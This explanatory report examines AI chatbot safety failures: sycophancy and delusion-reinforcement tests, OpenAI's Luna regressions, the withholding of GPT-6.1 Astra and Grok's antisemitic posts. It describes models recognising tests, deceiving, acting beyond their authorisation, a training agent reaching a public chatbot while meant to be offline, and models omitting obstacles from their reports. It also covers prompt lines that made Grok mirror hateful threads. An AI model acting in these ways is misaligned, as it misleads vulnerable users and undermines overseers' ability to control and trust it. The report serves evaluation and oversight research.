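| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |

GPT-4o became riskier as the conversation grew longer. Its risk score was 0.77 with no earlier conversation, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. GPT-5.2 became slightly less risky, and its safety score rose. A test of single messages would have underestimated both the danger of GPT-4o and the caution of GPT-5.2. IBTimes UK reported that when Lee asked for a letter explaining his theories to his relatives, GPT-5.2 refused to write it and proposed a different message.

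The study tested the original GPT-4o, released in May 2024, so it shows that the model was prone to confirming delusions well before the April 2025 update. It cannot show how much worse that update was. Nicholls and colleagues scored flattery and acceptance of delusions separately because praising a user and adopting his view of the world don't always go together. The model's flattery was mild, at 1.00 on the raters' scale, but its acceptance of Lee's delusions averaged 2.13, so a developer who tested only for praise could have passed it.

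The transcript is also evidence about GPT-5. The researchers made it in September 2025 with GPT-5 Instant in the ordinary ChatGPT interface, after OpenAI had reported the large fall in sycophancy but before it released the October update. The researcher was steering the conversation towards delusion, so the transcript shows what the model could do but not how often it did so.

Because the transcripts are identical, differences between the replies come from the models, not the user. But the test uses only one fictional user, Lee, who has one main delusion, and the researchers collected a single reply to nearly every message. They generated five extra replies in two cases, which were largely consistent with the first.

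*DelusionEval* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It tested models using conversations from 18 users, drawn from real episodes of psychological harm. Larger or newer models did not consistently do better, and longer conversations substantially increased the rate of harmful replies. GPT-5.4, a later model than GPT-5.2, showed more delusional behaviour when it had more of the conversation in view. The two studies may conflict because they used different material. Lee eventually claims a system administrator's power to edit reality, which a careful model can easily recognise as a sign of illness. Real conversations may give less obvious signs, which other studies have found models are worse at noticing.

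### Testing the app as well as the model

Most outside testers reach a model through its API, a connection meant for programmers. Users of the ChatGPT app may get different behaviour, because the developer can add a system prompt, memory and classifiers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested both routes in 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, again with Kimi K2 as the user. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every turn. The two routes gave very different results. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also reports that one model's behaviour through the API reversed within two months. Results from an API test may therefore not hold for the app, and they can go out of date without any announcement.

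Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, avoided part of this problem with the developers' help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to study how their apps differ from their APIs. OpenAI and Anthropic also scanned users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, though not the conversations themselves, to make its simulated users more realistic. In August 2026 Transluce published results on 14 kinds of behaviour, measured in more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic.

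Newer models did much better when the crisis was obvious. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reported that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 had reinforced delusions in up to 82% of simulated chats, while current chatbots almost never explicitly encouraged suicide. Most models were still too willing to help with fiction about suicide or with a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reported that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same reply. A model might urge the user to seek support and then supply the requested text, and a grader who checks only whether the reply mentions a crisis line would pass it.

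Transluce also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Digital Trends. Transluce's test was very large, but it covered models released up to July 2026, and OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT on 6 August (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). The favourable result probably applies to the earlier version, which most users may no longer have.

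### What flattering advice does to a quarrel

All these tests measure what the model says. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how sycophantic replies affect people. Participants discussed a personal conflict with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic model were significantly less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, a preference that appeared in two separate studies.

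The researchers looked for a cause in the replies and found that the sycophantic model was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or discuss that person's perspective. This exploratory analysis suggests a mechanism but does not prove one. The idea is plausible, because someone who has just described his sister's unfairness at length probably needs a reminder that she has her own version. Cheng and colleagues found the effects across a broad population, which suggests that flattery can also be a danger to people who are well and familiar with the technology.

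A study of this kind can show that flattery changes what people intend to do, which no test of the model alone can show. It does not establish whether the participants would later have made up with the other person. Participants preferred the flattering model, which fits the result of OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025.

### When a model recognises the test

A model might behave well in a test because it can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research, which examines models for deception, tested GPT-5 for OpenAI before its release. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use.

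The figure comes from tests of deception, and the rate for sycophancy could be higher or lower. Recognising a test also doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. Within individual test settings, Apollo Research found no consistent link between GPT-5's awareness of being tested and how often it deceived. But a model can probably recognise a test fairly easily when a simulated user claims within a few turns to have discovered the secret of the universe, so the worry applies to several of the studies above.

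OpenAI's measurement on live traffic is the best check for ordinary flattery, because it involved real users. GPT-5 improved at least as much on live traffic as in offline tests, which would be surprising if it had been behaving well only when tested. Random samples of traffic are much less useful for delusions, because OpenAI estimates that only about seven in 10,000 weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Testers therefore have to simulate such conversations, but they can make the simulations harder to recognise. Transluce did this with patterns from real chats, and Nicholls and colleagues had a person write Lee's side of the transcript. Some researchers instead look for sycophancy in a model's internal activity.

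### Contradiction and coldness

Another objection is that training a model against agreement will make it argue with everyone. A test that includes only mistaken users would reward this. If a model receives 100 messages from users who are mistaken and 100 from users who are right, and contradicts all 200, it never endorses a mistake but is wrong half the time. A better model might correct 90 of the mistaken users and wrongly contradict five of the others, making 15 errors. The first model would still score higher on the mistaken users alone. Adding users who are right to the test solves this problem with little extra work. OpenAI's published sycophancy results for GPT-5 include no measure of needless disagreement, so they don't show whether the model also became more contrary.

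Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold when it replaced GPT-4o. Nicholls and colleagues offer some evidence that a model need not be cold to be safe. Their raters scored warmth separately from risk, and GPT-4o was the least warm of the five models, below both of the safer ones. The safer models often drew on the relationship Lee believed he had with the chatbot. They took responsibility for their supposed earlier replies, so that he would not feel betrayed when they stopped agreeing with him. This evidence is limited because the GPT-4o that users missed in August 2025 was a later and more personable version than the one in the study.

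Warmth itself can also harm some users. For example, repeatedly reassuring someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feed the compulsion. Researchers have tried to account for such differences between users with an auditing method called SIM-VAIL. They combined five vulnerabilities, including this disorder, depression and insecure attachment, with six things a user might want from the conversation. The resulting 30 simulated users had 810 conversations with nine chatbots, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. The conversations lasted at most ten turns, less than a tenth of the length of Lee's, so the method covers many kinds of user but could miss harm that builds up slowly.

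## GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Astra: one model released with regressions, one withheld

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had mixed test results for two models, and released one but withheld the other. In May 2025 it had promised to treat both hallucination (confident false statements) and deception as launch-blocking. It gave GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model, to people who use ChatGPT for free, and three weeks later replaced it with a version that made more factual errors. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a large model meant to carry out long tasks with little supervision, which had failed on deception.

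### How Luna reached free users

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Luna and a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, in late September. According to its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained both with methods similar to those it used for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. At first Luna was available for work and coding but not for ordinary chat. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reported that both models beat their GPT-5.6 counterparts in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what people intend and is honest about it. OpenAI chose some of the tasks because they tend to elicit dishonesty, so the results don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use.

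GPT-6 came to ordinary chat on 7 October. Paying users got it first, and users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan got Luna a day later, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. The company claimed that GPT-6 was better than its predecessor at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training, admitting what it could not do and avoiding needless refusals.

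OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card published that day, has a separate section of tests for users under 18. According to unconfirmed figures, Luna scored 0.904 there on sexual content, against 0.984 for an earlier model, and also did worse on emotional reliance. If those figures are right, and if the score is the share of replies that follow OpenAI's policy, failures rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%. OpenAI had said in September, in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, that the flagship applied age-appropriate limits more consistently, but a smaller model trained in a similar way doesn't necessarily share that improvement.

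Also on 7 October, the American watchdog Common Sense Media published a test of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens, a mode that OpenAI launched in August. Its researchers posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). The chatbot refused sexual role play. But when given 201 prompts that three child psychiatrists had identified as needing a crisis response, it provided a hotline number for only 23% of them, down from 33% for the previous version. It referred users to a specific professional in 58% of cases, down from 68%. These figures come from Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, which notes that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute behind the test.

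OpenAI objected that most of the testing might have happened before the parental controls were fully active. That could explain why parents received few alerts, but not why the chatbot mentioned hotlines less often. The testing ended before GPT-6 reached ordinary chat, so it provides no evidence about Luna. It does show that a product designed to be safer can get worse on one of the most important measures.

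### A shorter, less flattering version

On 29 October OpenAI replaced Luna with a version meant to give shorter answers in less flattering language. Infobae reported that the new version went to free and Go users and to people who use ChatGPT without logging in, while Plus and Pro subscribers get it only when they run out of GPT-6 messages. OpenAI has also adjusted ChatGPT's tone in the other direction. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) presented GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than the previous chat model.

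The new Luna had a higher rate of factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures. It still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI showed these rates only in a chart, but it gave exact results for its health tests, all of which fell:

| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 | −2.2 |
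| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 | −4.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 | −1.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 | −0.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 | −3.05 |

HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic conversations about health. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, who wrote criteria for a good reply, and a model earns points by meeting them. There are 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, or about ten per conversation. Shorter replies usually meet fewer criteria, and the average reply shrank by about 12%, from 3,361 characters to 2,970. But the main score fell even though OpenAI adjusts it for length.

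Shortening replies could also raise some error rates even if the model had lost no knowledge. Suppose a reply makes 20 factual claims, two of them wrong. If the model leaves out five of the correct claims, the error rate per claim rises from 10% to 13%, although the user reads the same two mistakes. But the share of replies that contain a mistake would not change, so shortening could explain all six results only if every measure counted errors per claim.

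### Is the fall in MentalHealthBench more than chance?

MentalHealthBench is OpenAI's test of how a model responds in mental health situations. OpenAI lists it separately from its "dynamic" mental health benchmarks, in which simulated users put the model under pressure. It is also distinct from *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a clinician-reviewed set of mental health conversations that researchers extracted from HealthBench. If OpenAI scores MentalHealthBench like HealthBench, a result near 50 means the model earned about half the available points. A model could lose points by leaving out a useful question as well as by encouraging a delusion, so the score would not show how many replies were dangerous.

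OpenAI gave a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version. The standard error indicates how far a score would typically move by chance if the company repeated the test. Suppose that the old version's score had the same standard error, and that the two scores varied independently. Then

standard error of the difference = √(0.97² + 0.97²) ≈ 1.37

(51.73 − 48.68) / 1.37 ≈ 2.2

The gap is about 2.2 standard errors. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 2.6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 0.4 to 5.7 points, so the fall could be trivial or fairly serious.

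The calculation assumes that the two scores are independent, which is doubtful because OpenAI presumably gave both versions the same questions. A set of questions that is hard for one version will tend to be hard for the other, so the difference between their scores will vary less than the calculation implies. If the correlation between the scores is 0.5, the standard error of the difference drops to 0.97 and the gap equals 3.1 standard errors. Chance is a poor explanation for the fall because all five health scores fell, although a long list of tests will include a few large falls by chance. The HealthBench variants are related, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

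The model probably did get slightly worse at this test, but scores can also be wrong for reasons that a standard error doesn't capture. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the evaluation. The model had been out since the start of the month.

### The missing score for flattery

Whether the October update was worth its regressions depends on how much less it flatters people. OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in 2025, but its release note for the new Luna contained no sample conversations or comparative results on flattering tone, according to the AI news site Mixed, cited by Infobae.

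OpenAI's other recent cards also give the subject less prominence than the GPT-5 card did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy in its chapters on health, hallucination or alignment. The health and hallucination chapters of the 7 October card and of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, have none either. All three cards have a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, but deception is a different fault. GPT-6 Astra's deception tests, for instance, involve coding work and a broken search tool, and a model could report honestly on both while still overpraising a user's business plan.

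OpenAI may well measure sycophancy internally, and a result could appear under another heading. Without a prominent sycophancy figure, though, users can see how much the October update reduced accuracy but have to trust that it improved tone.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes continued a task without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1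 Astra launch*.

The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means giving up before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and restraint. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent gets 100 tasks and can finish 20 of them only by using a service the user hasn't authorised. A lazy agent finishes 60 tasks and never oversteps. A persistent one finishes all 80 permitted tasks, and 10 of the others by breaking the rules. If the developer rewards only finished tasks, the persistent agent scores 90, while a hard-working agent that obeys the rules scores 80. The reward then encourages overstepping, much as thumbs-up ratings encouraged flattery in GPT-4o. OpenAI plans to look for the root cause and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour, while keeping the same base model for later versions, according to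 Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

OpenAI had recent reasons to take overstepping seriously. On 20 September, another of its models, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline, had found a way to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's agents had also broken into outside websites that summer, and regulators and the press were watching the company. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have cancelled the model without these incidents and the scrutiny. The news reports include no scores for the model, so the size of the regression is also unknown.

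GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, also had this fault. The UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. So when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for being worse, it was comparing it with a model that already overstepped its limits.

### When one score rises and another falls

The May 2025 promise included no rule for mixed results. A very strict rule would be to release a model only if it is what economists call a Pareto improvement, meaning that nothing gets worse. OpenAI claimed a Pareto improvement for GPT-6 Astra, which was safer with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. Neither GPT-6.1 Astra nor the October Luna would meet this rule.

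Taken literally, though, the rule would block nearly every release. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on a new version that is exactly as good as the old one, about ten of the scores will fall by chance. The developer could ignore any fall of less than two standard errors, but the probability of at least one false alarm would still be 1 − 0.977²⁰, or about 37%. The sensible response to an alarm is to repeat the test with new prompts, which delays a release without cancelling it. Luna's score on MentalHealthBench would have set off such an alarm.

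Another option is to set a minimum for each score. Jain's reference to a bar suggests something like this. If the minimum for factual accuracy was the level of the August model, the October Luna passed. But a model can then lose its gains bit by bit over several updates without falling below the minimum.

A developer can also accept a loss on one measure in exchange for a gain on another. OpenAI may have done this with Luna, and there is a case for it. Flattery does harm, and a model that praises less but makes a few more mistakes could be better for many people. But making that case requires measuring the gain. OpenAI could also easily have kept the 7 October version running while engineers looked for a way to change the tone without losing accuracy. It had the same option with GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and in that case it chose to wait.

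OpenAI's later decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that deception doesn't automatically block a launch either. It released that model together with GPT-6.2 Sol, although both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, a milder form of the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. On most other alignment tests, the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. According to the card, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length, both models had also become easier to talk out of their safety rules, and OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests they refuse. In the newsletter's assessment, this only partly solved the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its largely unchanged alignment scores less reassuring. None of the headline findings that the newsletter quotes is about flattery.

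The difference may be one of degree, or OpenAI may tolerate incomplete reports but not unauthorised actions. What it has published shows that not every regression in honesty or accuracy stops a release, as a simple reading of its promise would suggest.

### Who makes the decision

OpenAI has named the bodies that oversee safety, but not the person who approves changes to a model's tone. A diagram in its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* lists three bodies under internal governance, giving only their initials. They are the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which advises the company's leaders on the risks covered by the Preparedness Framework; the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC); and the Deployment Safety Board (DSB).

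The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that breaks into other companies' systems is much closer to the harms the framework covers than a chatbot that gives slightly worse health advice. This may partly explain why OpenAI responded more firmly to GPT-6.1 Astra.

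Jain explained the cancellation publicly, so users at least know which team's objections counted. For the October Luna, OpenAI kept the previous version's safeguards and published the lower scores in an addendum to a system card, which few of the people who use ChatGPT without logging in are likely to read.

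## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

After xAI changed Grok's system prompt in July 2025, the chatbot posted antisemitic abuse on X for much of a day. Two earlier Microsoft chatbots had shown how this could happen.

### Tay and Bing Chat

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in conversation. Two days later Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that a group of users had mounted a coordinated attack on a weakness in the bot within its first 24 hours. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but Lee called its failure to prepare for this one a "critical oversight". He also cited XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China. According to Motherboard, XiaoIce had never met such abuse, so Microsoft had evidently learned little from it about hostile users.

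In February 2023 journalists and researchers got Bing Chat to become emotional and sometimes hostile in private conversations, mostly in long sessions. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could "confuse" the underlying model, and limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. The limits had little effect on most people, because the majority found their answer within five exchanges and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft then raised the session limit in steps, to 20 exchanges by 25 March, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

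Grok was exposed to both problems because it answered in public, where people enjoyed provoking it, and because the text already in a thread could change how it replied.

### The prompt change of May 2025

Grok's system prompt had already caused trouble in February 2025, when X users found that someone had changed it to stop Grok from naming Elon Musk, who founded xAI and owns X, in answers about people who spread misinformation. xAI blamed one of its employees who had previously worked at OpenAI.

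On 14 May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked. It also expressed doubt that six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. Two days later xAI attributed Grok's behaviour to an "unauthorized modification" and restored the previous prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*.

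Whoever changed Grok's prompt had bypassed xAI's existing review. The company promised stricter checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour team to look for problems in Grok's answers that automated systems missed. It also said it would publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so that the public could comment on every change (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

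### Sixteen hours in July

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. According to PolitiFact, over the holiday weekend xAI added lines to the published prompt telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) noted that such claims had to be substantiated.

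At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated code that Grok's bot on X depended on. According to the company, the update unexpectedly restored old instructions on how Grok should interpret users' posts. Grok then praised Hitler, named itself after him and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which 16 members of Congress from both parties sent to Musk on 21 July, said Grok had endorsed violence against Jews and repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour.

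The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 pm on Tuesday. xAI says it noticed the replies that morning. If that means morning in California, the company took at least three hours to act. It then stopped Grok's public replies but left private chat running (Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*). X deleted some of the posts several hours after they appeared.

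On Saturday 12 July, xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior". The company said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it published the new prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Musk gave other explanations, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On the day of the apology, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that the foundation model, the underlying trained model, had taken in too much "garbage" (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). These explanations are compatible with xAI's, because a prompt can only bring out what a model has learned to write. Some users were certainly trying to elicit offensive posts, but xAI had chosen both the model and its instructions.

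### How a few lines can change a reply

For each reply, the model receives one long text containing the developer's instructions, the thread so far and the post that tagged the bot, and writes a likely continuation. Training makes some continuations, such as abuse, less likely, but the instructions can make them more likely again.

xAI found the lines responsible by ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt and comparing the replies. Willison (2025) reproduced the company's account. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". A model trained on internet text has read many people who describe themselves this way, some of whom go on to write about Jews as Grok did. The instruction didn't mention Jews, but it probably made that kind of writing more likely.

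Another instruction was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. This would produce a friendly answer in a thread about gardening, but in a thread full of hate speech it meant matching the hateful tone. Grok also had to reply like a human, be engaging and not repeat information from the original post, which discouraged dull factual replies and probably refusals too.

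xAI concluded that the lines had led Grok to set aside its core values in order to engage users, and to reinforce views that users had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech. This is close to sycophancy, except that Grok was agreeing with a crowd.

A simple formula with invented numbers shows why an ordinary test could miss the effect. Let the hostility of a reply, from 0 to 1, be

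r = (1 − m)b + mt

where b is the hostility of the bot's own manner, t is that of the thread, and m is how far the bot mirrors the thread. Suppose the old prompt gives b = 0.05 and m = 0.1. The new one makes the bot blunter (b = 0.3) and much more imitative (m = 0.7). In a polite thread with t = 0.05, hostility rises from 0.05 to about 0.13, which a tester might take for a livelier style. In a hostile thread with t = 0.8, it rises from about 0.13 to 0.65.

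### Why a public bot is harder to test

In a private chat, one user sets the tone and is usually the only reader, but a bot on X may read posts by dozens of strangers before replying. Users also share whatever makes the bot misbehave, so others can repeat a successful provocation hundreds of times within an hour.

Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat, a limit on the number of exchanges in a conversation, would have helped less with Grok because Grok joins threads that are already long instead of starting each conversation empty. xAI could have let Grok read less of each thread, but Grok would then have given worse answers when users asked whether an earlier post was true.

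### Which check would have caught it

xAI could have tested the change by replaying real threads. The developer takes, say, 1,000 recent threads in which users tagged the bot, and generates replies with both the old and the new instructions without posting any. A classifier or another model then counts the hateful ones. Grok's threads were public, so xAI had plenty of material, and its ablation tests after the incident show that it could run such experiments.

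Testers should include many more hostile threads than a random sample would contain, because a random sample can miss a rare fault. If a tester sees no hateful replies in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A bot that writes no hateful replies on 1,000 random threads could therefore still have a rate of 0.3%, or 150 hateful posts a day if it writes 50,000 replies a day. Grok's fault was probably frequent enough in hostile threads that a few hundred of them would have revealed it.

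The test must also use the exact prompt that the model receives. xAI said the old instructions had entered the prompt unexpectedly, so a reviewer who read only the current prompt file might have approved it. Software could also compare the prompt the model receives with the approved one and stop the release if they differ, which would take even less work.

A fixed set of test threads can't include everything users will later invent, as Microsoft found with Tay. The developer can reduce that risk by first using the new prompt for a small share of replies, and by running a hate-speech classifier on each reply before posting it. The classifier would sometimes block a reply that quotes a Nazi slogan to explain it. For a public account, this is a minor drawback, because a person can review the blocked reply and post it later.

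All this means treating a new system prompt as a release, with a version number, test results and someone who approves it. A company could still return to an earlier, tested prompt without a new review, which is usually what an emergency requires. This largely answers the objection that reviews would stop companies from changing prompts within minutes in an emergency, which is what makes prompts useful.

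### Whether xAI kept its May promises

xAI did publish system prompts, and journalists used them to examine the July changes. But the line about offending people who are politically correct was not in the history of published prompts, as Willison pointed out. xAI was publishing them by hand, and he recommended automatic publication whenever a new prompt goes live. Some anti-misuse instructions that xAI apparently added in late August also became public only later.

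It is harder to judge whether xAI kept its promise of review. In May it had promised to stop employees from editing the prompt on their own, but in July a code update changed the instructions. Someone may have reviewed that update without noticing what it would bring back. If so, xAI kept its promise but reviewed the wrong thing. The members of Congress asked what checks the company had introduced after May and whether it had seen any signs of antisemitism before either update.

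The monitoring team should have been watching when the update went live late on Monday. xAI says it discovered the abusive posts the next morning. They may have become numerous only on Tuesday, in which case missing them overnight doesn't show that the monitoring was poor. The delay after the discovery is harder to excuse, because xAI could have paused the bot while it looked for the cause.

### Grok 4 finds the joke online

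xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the posts. Within a week some users had asked it for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found the viral joke about the Hitler name and gave that as its answer, according to Willison (2025). Grok's earlier replies had become source material for a newer model. Removing the July instructions could not prevent this, because the posts and people's jokes about them were still online.

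When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and adopted that view. xAI changed the prompt to require independent analysis and promised to fix the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

In January 2026 Common Sense Media tested Grok's app, website and X account, and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" (*AI Risk Assessment*, 2026). The rating also reflects poor age checks and failing content moderation, so it doesn't show how often Grok was still producing hateful posts.

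### What xAI measures

xAI had published a draft risk framework in February 2025, before the May and July incidents. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) still had placeholders such as "X%" where thresholds belonged. The full version followed on 20 August, six weeks after the posts. In it xAI wrote that it had assessed its models in real-world settings and found no high levels of "concerning propensities", its term for tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. That is difficult to reconcile with its own finding in July that Grok had reinforced hate speech to engage users.

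The framework set one threshold for such propensities, a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when pressured to lie. Grok 4 passed with 43%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the company's thresholds "near-meaningless". MASK is also poorly suited to detecting hateful views, because a model that sincerely stated one would count as honest. xAI kept the threshold in December 2025 but left it out of the section on loss of control in June 2026.

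The June version requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also lists possible reasons for an extra evaluation, including an updated model, a serious incident and a new use that materially increases risk. xAI does not name system prompt changes, although a broad reading of the list could include them.

xAI reports test results in model cards, its equivalent of system cards. Fortune (2025) criticised the company in July for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, and the card appeared on 20 August. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers the website and the version for businesses, but not the bot on X. It names the system prompt as the main safeguard against deception, bias and sycophancy, so xAI was relying on the same control that had failed in July. The input filters it lists cover biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and CSAM.

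The card includes a test of political bias. xAI asked Grok paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. Another model scored each pair 0 for even-handed replies, 0.5 for some bias and 1 for significant bias. Grok 4 averaged 0.36. The test would have missed some of the July behaviour, because a bot that insulted both groups equally would score 0.

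Later cards changed the tests:

| Model and date of card | Sycophancy | Political or epistemic bias | Dishonesty on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 7% | 0.36 (average score) | 43% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 4% | none reported | 27% |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 0.01% | 20.4% | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 0.04% | none reported | 1.90% |

The rows do not form a trend because xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* uses the company's own sycophancy test instead of Anthropic's, and a corrected version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role play as lying. The sycophancy tests in the table measure whether a model accepts a user's wrong answer to a factual question, which is a different behaviour from matching the tone of a hostile thread.

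xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has no separate test of hate speech or tone. Its general refusal test covers xAI's main policy categories, and the model complied with 0.93% of harmful requests. But a bot can produce hate speech without any request to refuse, by imitating the posts above its own. When the card appeared, xAI had yet to add Grok 4.6 to X, so it still had time to test the model on real threads. All these tests examine what a model writes, though researchers can also measure a persona inside it.

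xAI has made some progress. It tested Grok 4.1 with the system prompt that users would actually get, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). But a model that follows instructions better also follows bad ones better. When auditors gave Grok 4.20 system prompts that encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of cases, against 16% for Grok 4, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) attributes this to improved instruction-following. A careless edit could therefore do more damage in a newer model, which strengthens the case for testing every prompt change.

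### The case for a less restricted chatbot

xAI describes its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and Musk used the same phrase to set Grok 4.5 apart from its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company wants its models to refuse clearly criminal requests without avoiding sensitive or controversial questions. There is something to this. Newspapers and official bodies make mistakes, and a chatbot that only repeats them will repeat their mistakes to millions of people. Someone who asks an awkward question about crime or immigration deserves an answer with evidence.

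The members of Congress replied that protecting free speech and open dialogue is different from promoting anti-Jewish rhetoric. They thought it especially dangerous to market an antisemitic chatbot as "truth-seeking", because the label lends authority to its claims. The instructions blamed for the posts concerned bluntness, tone and engagement, and had little to do with whether the chatbot's claims were true.

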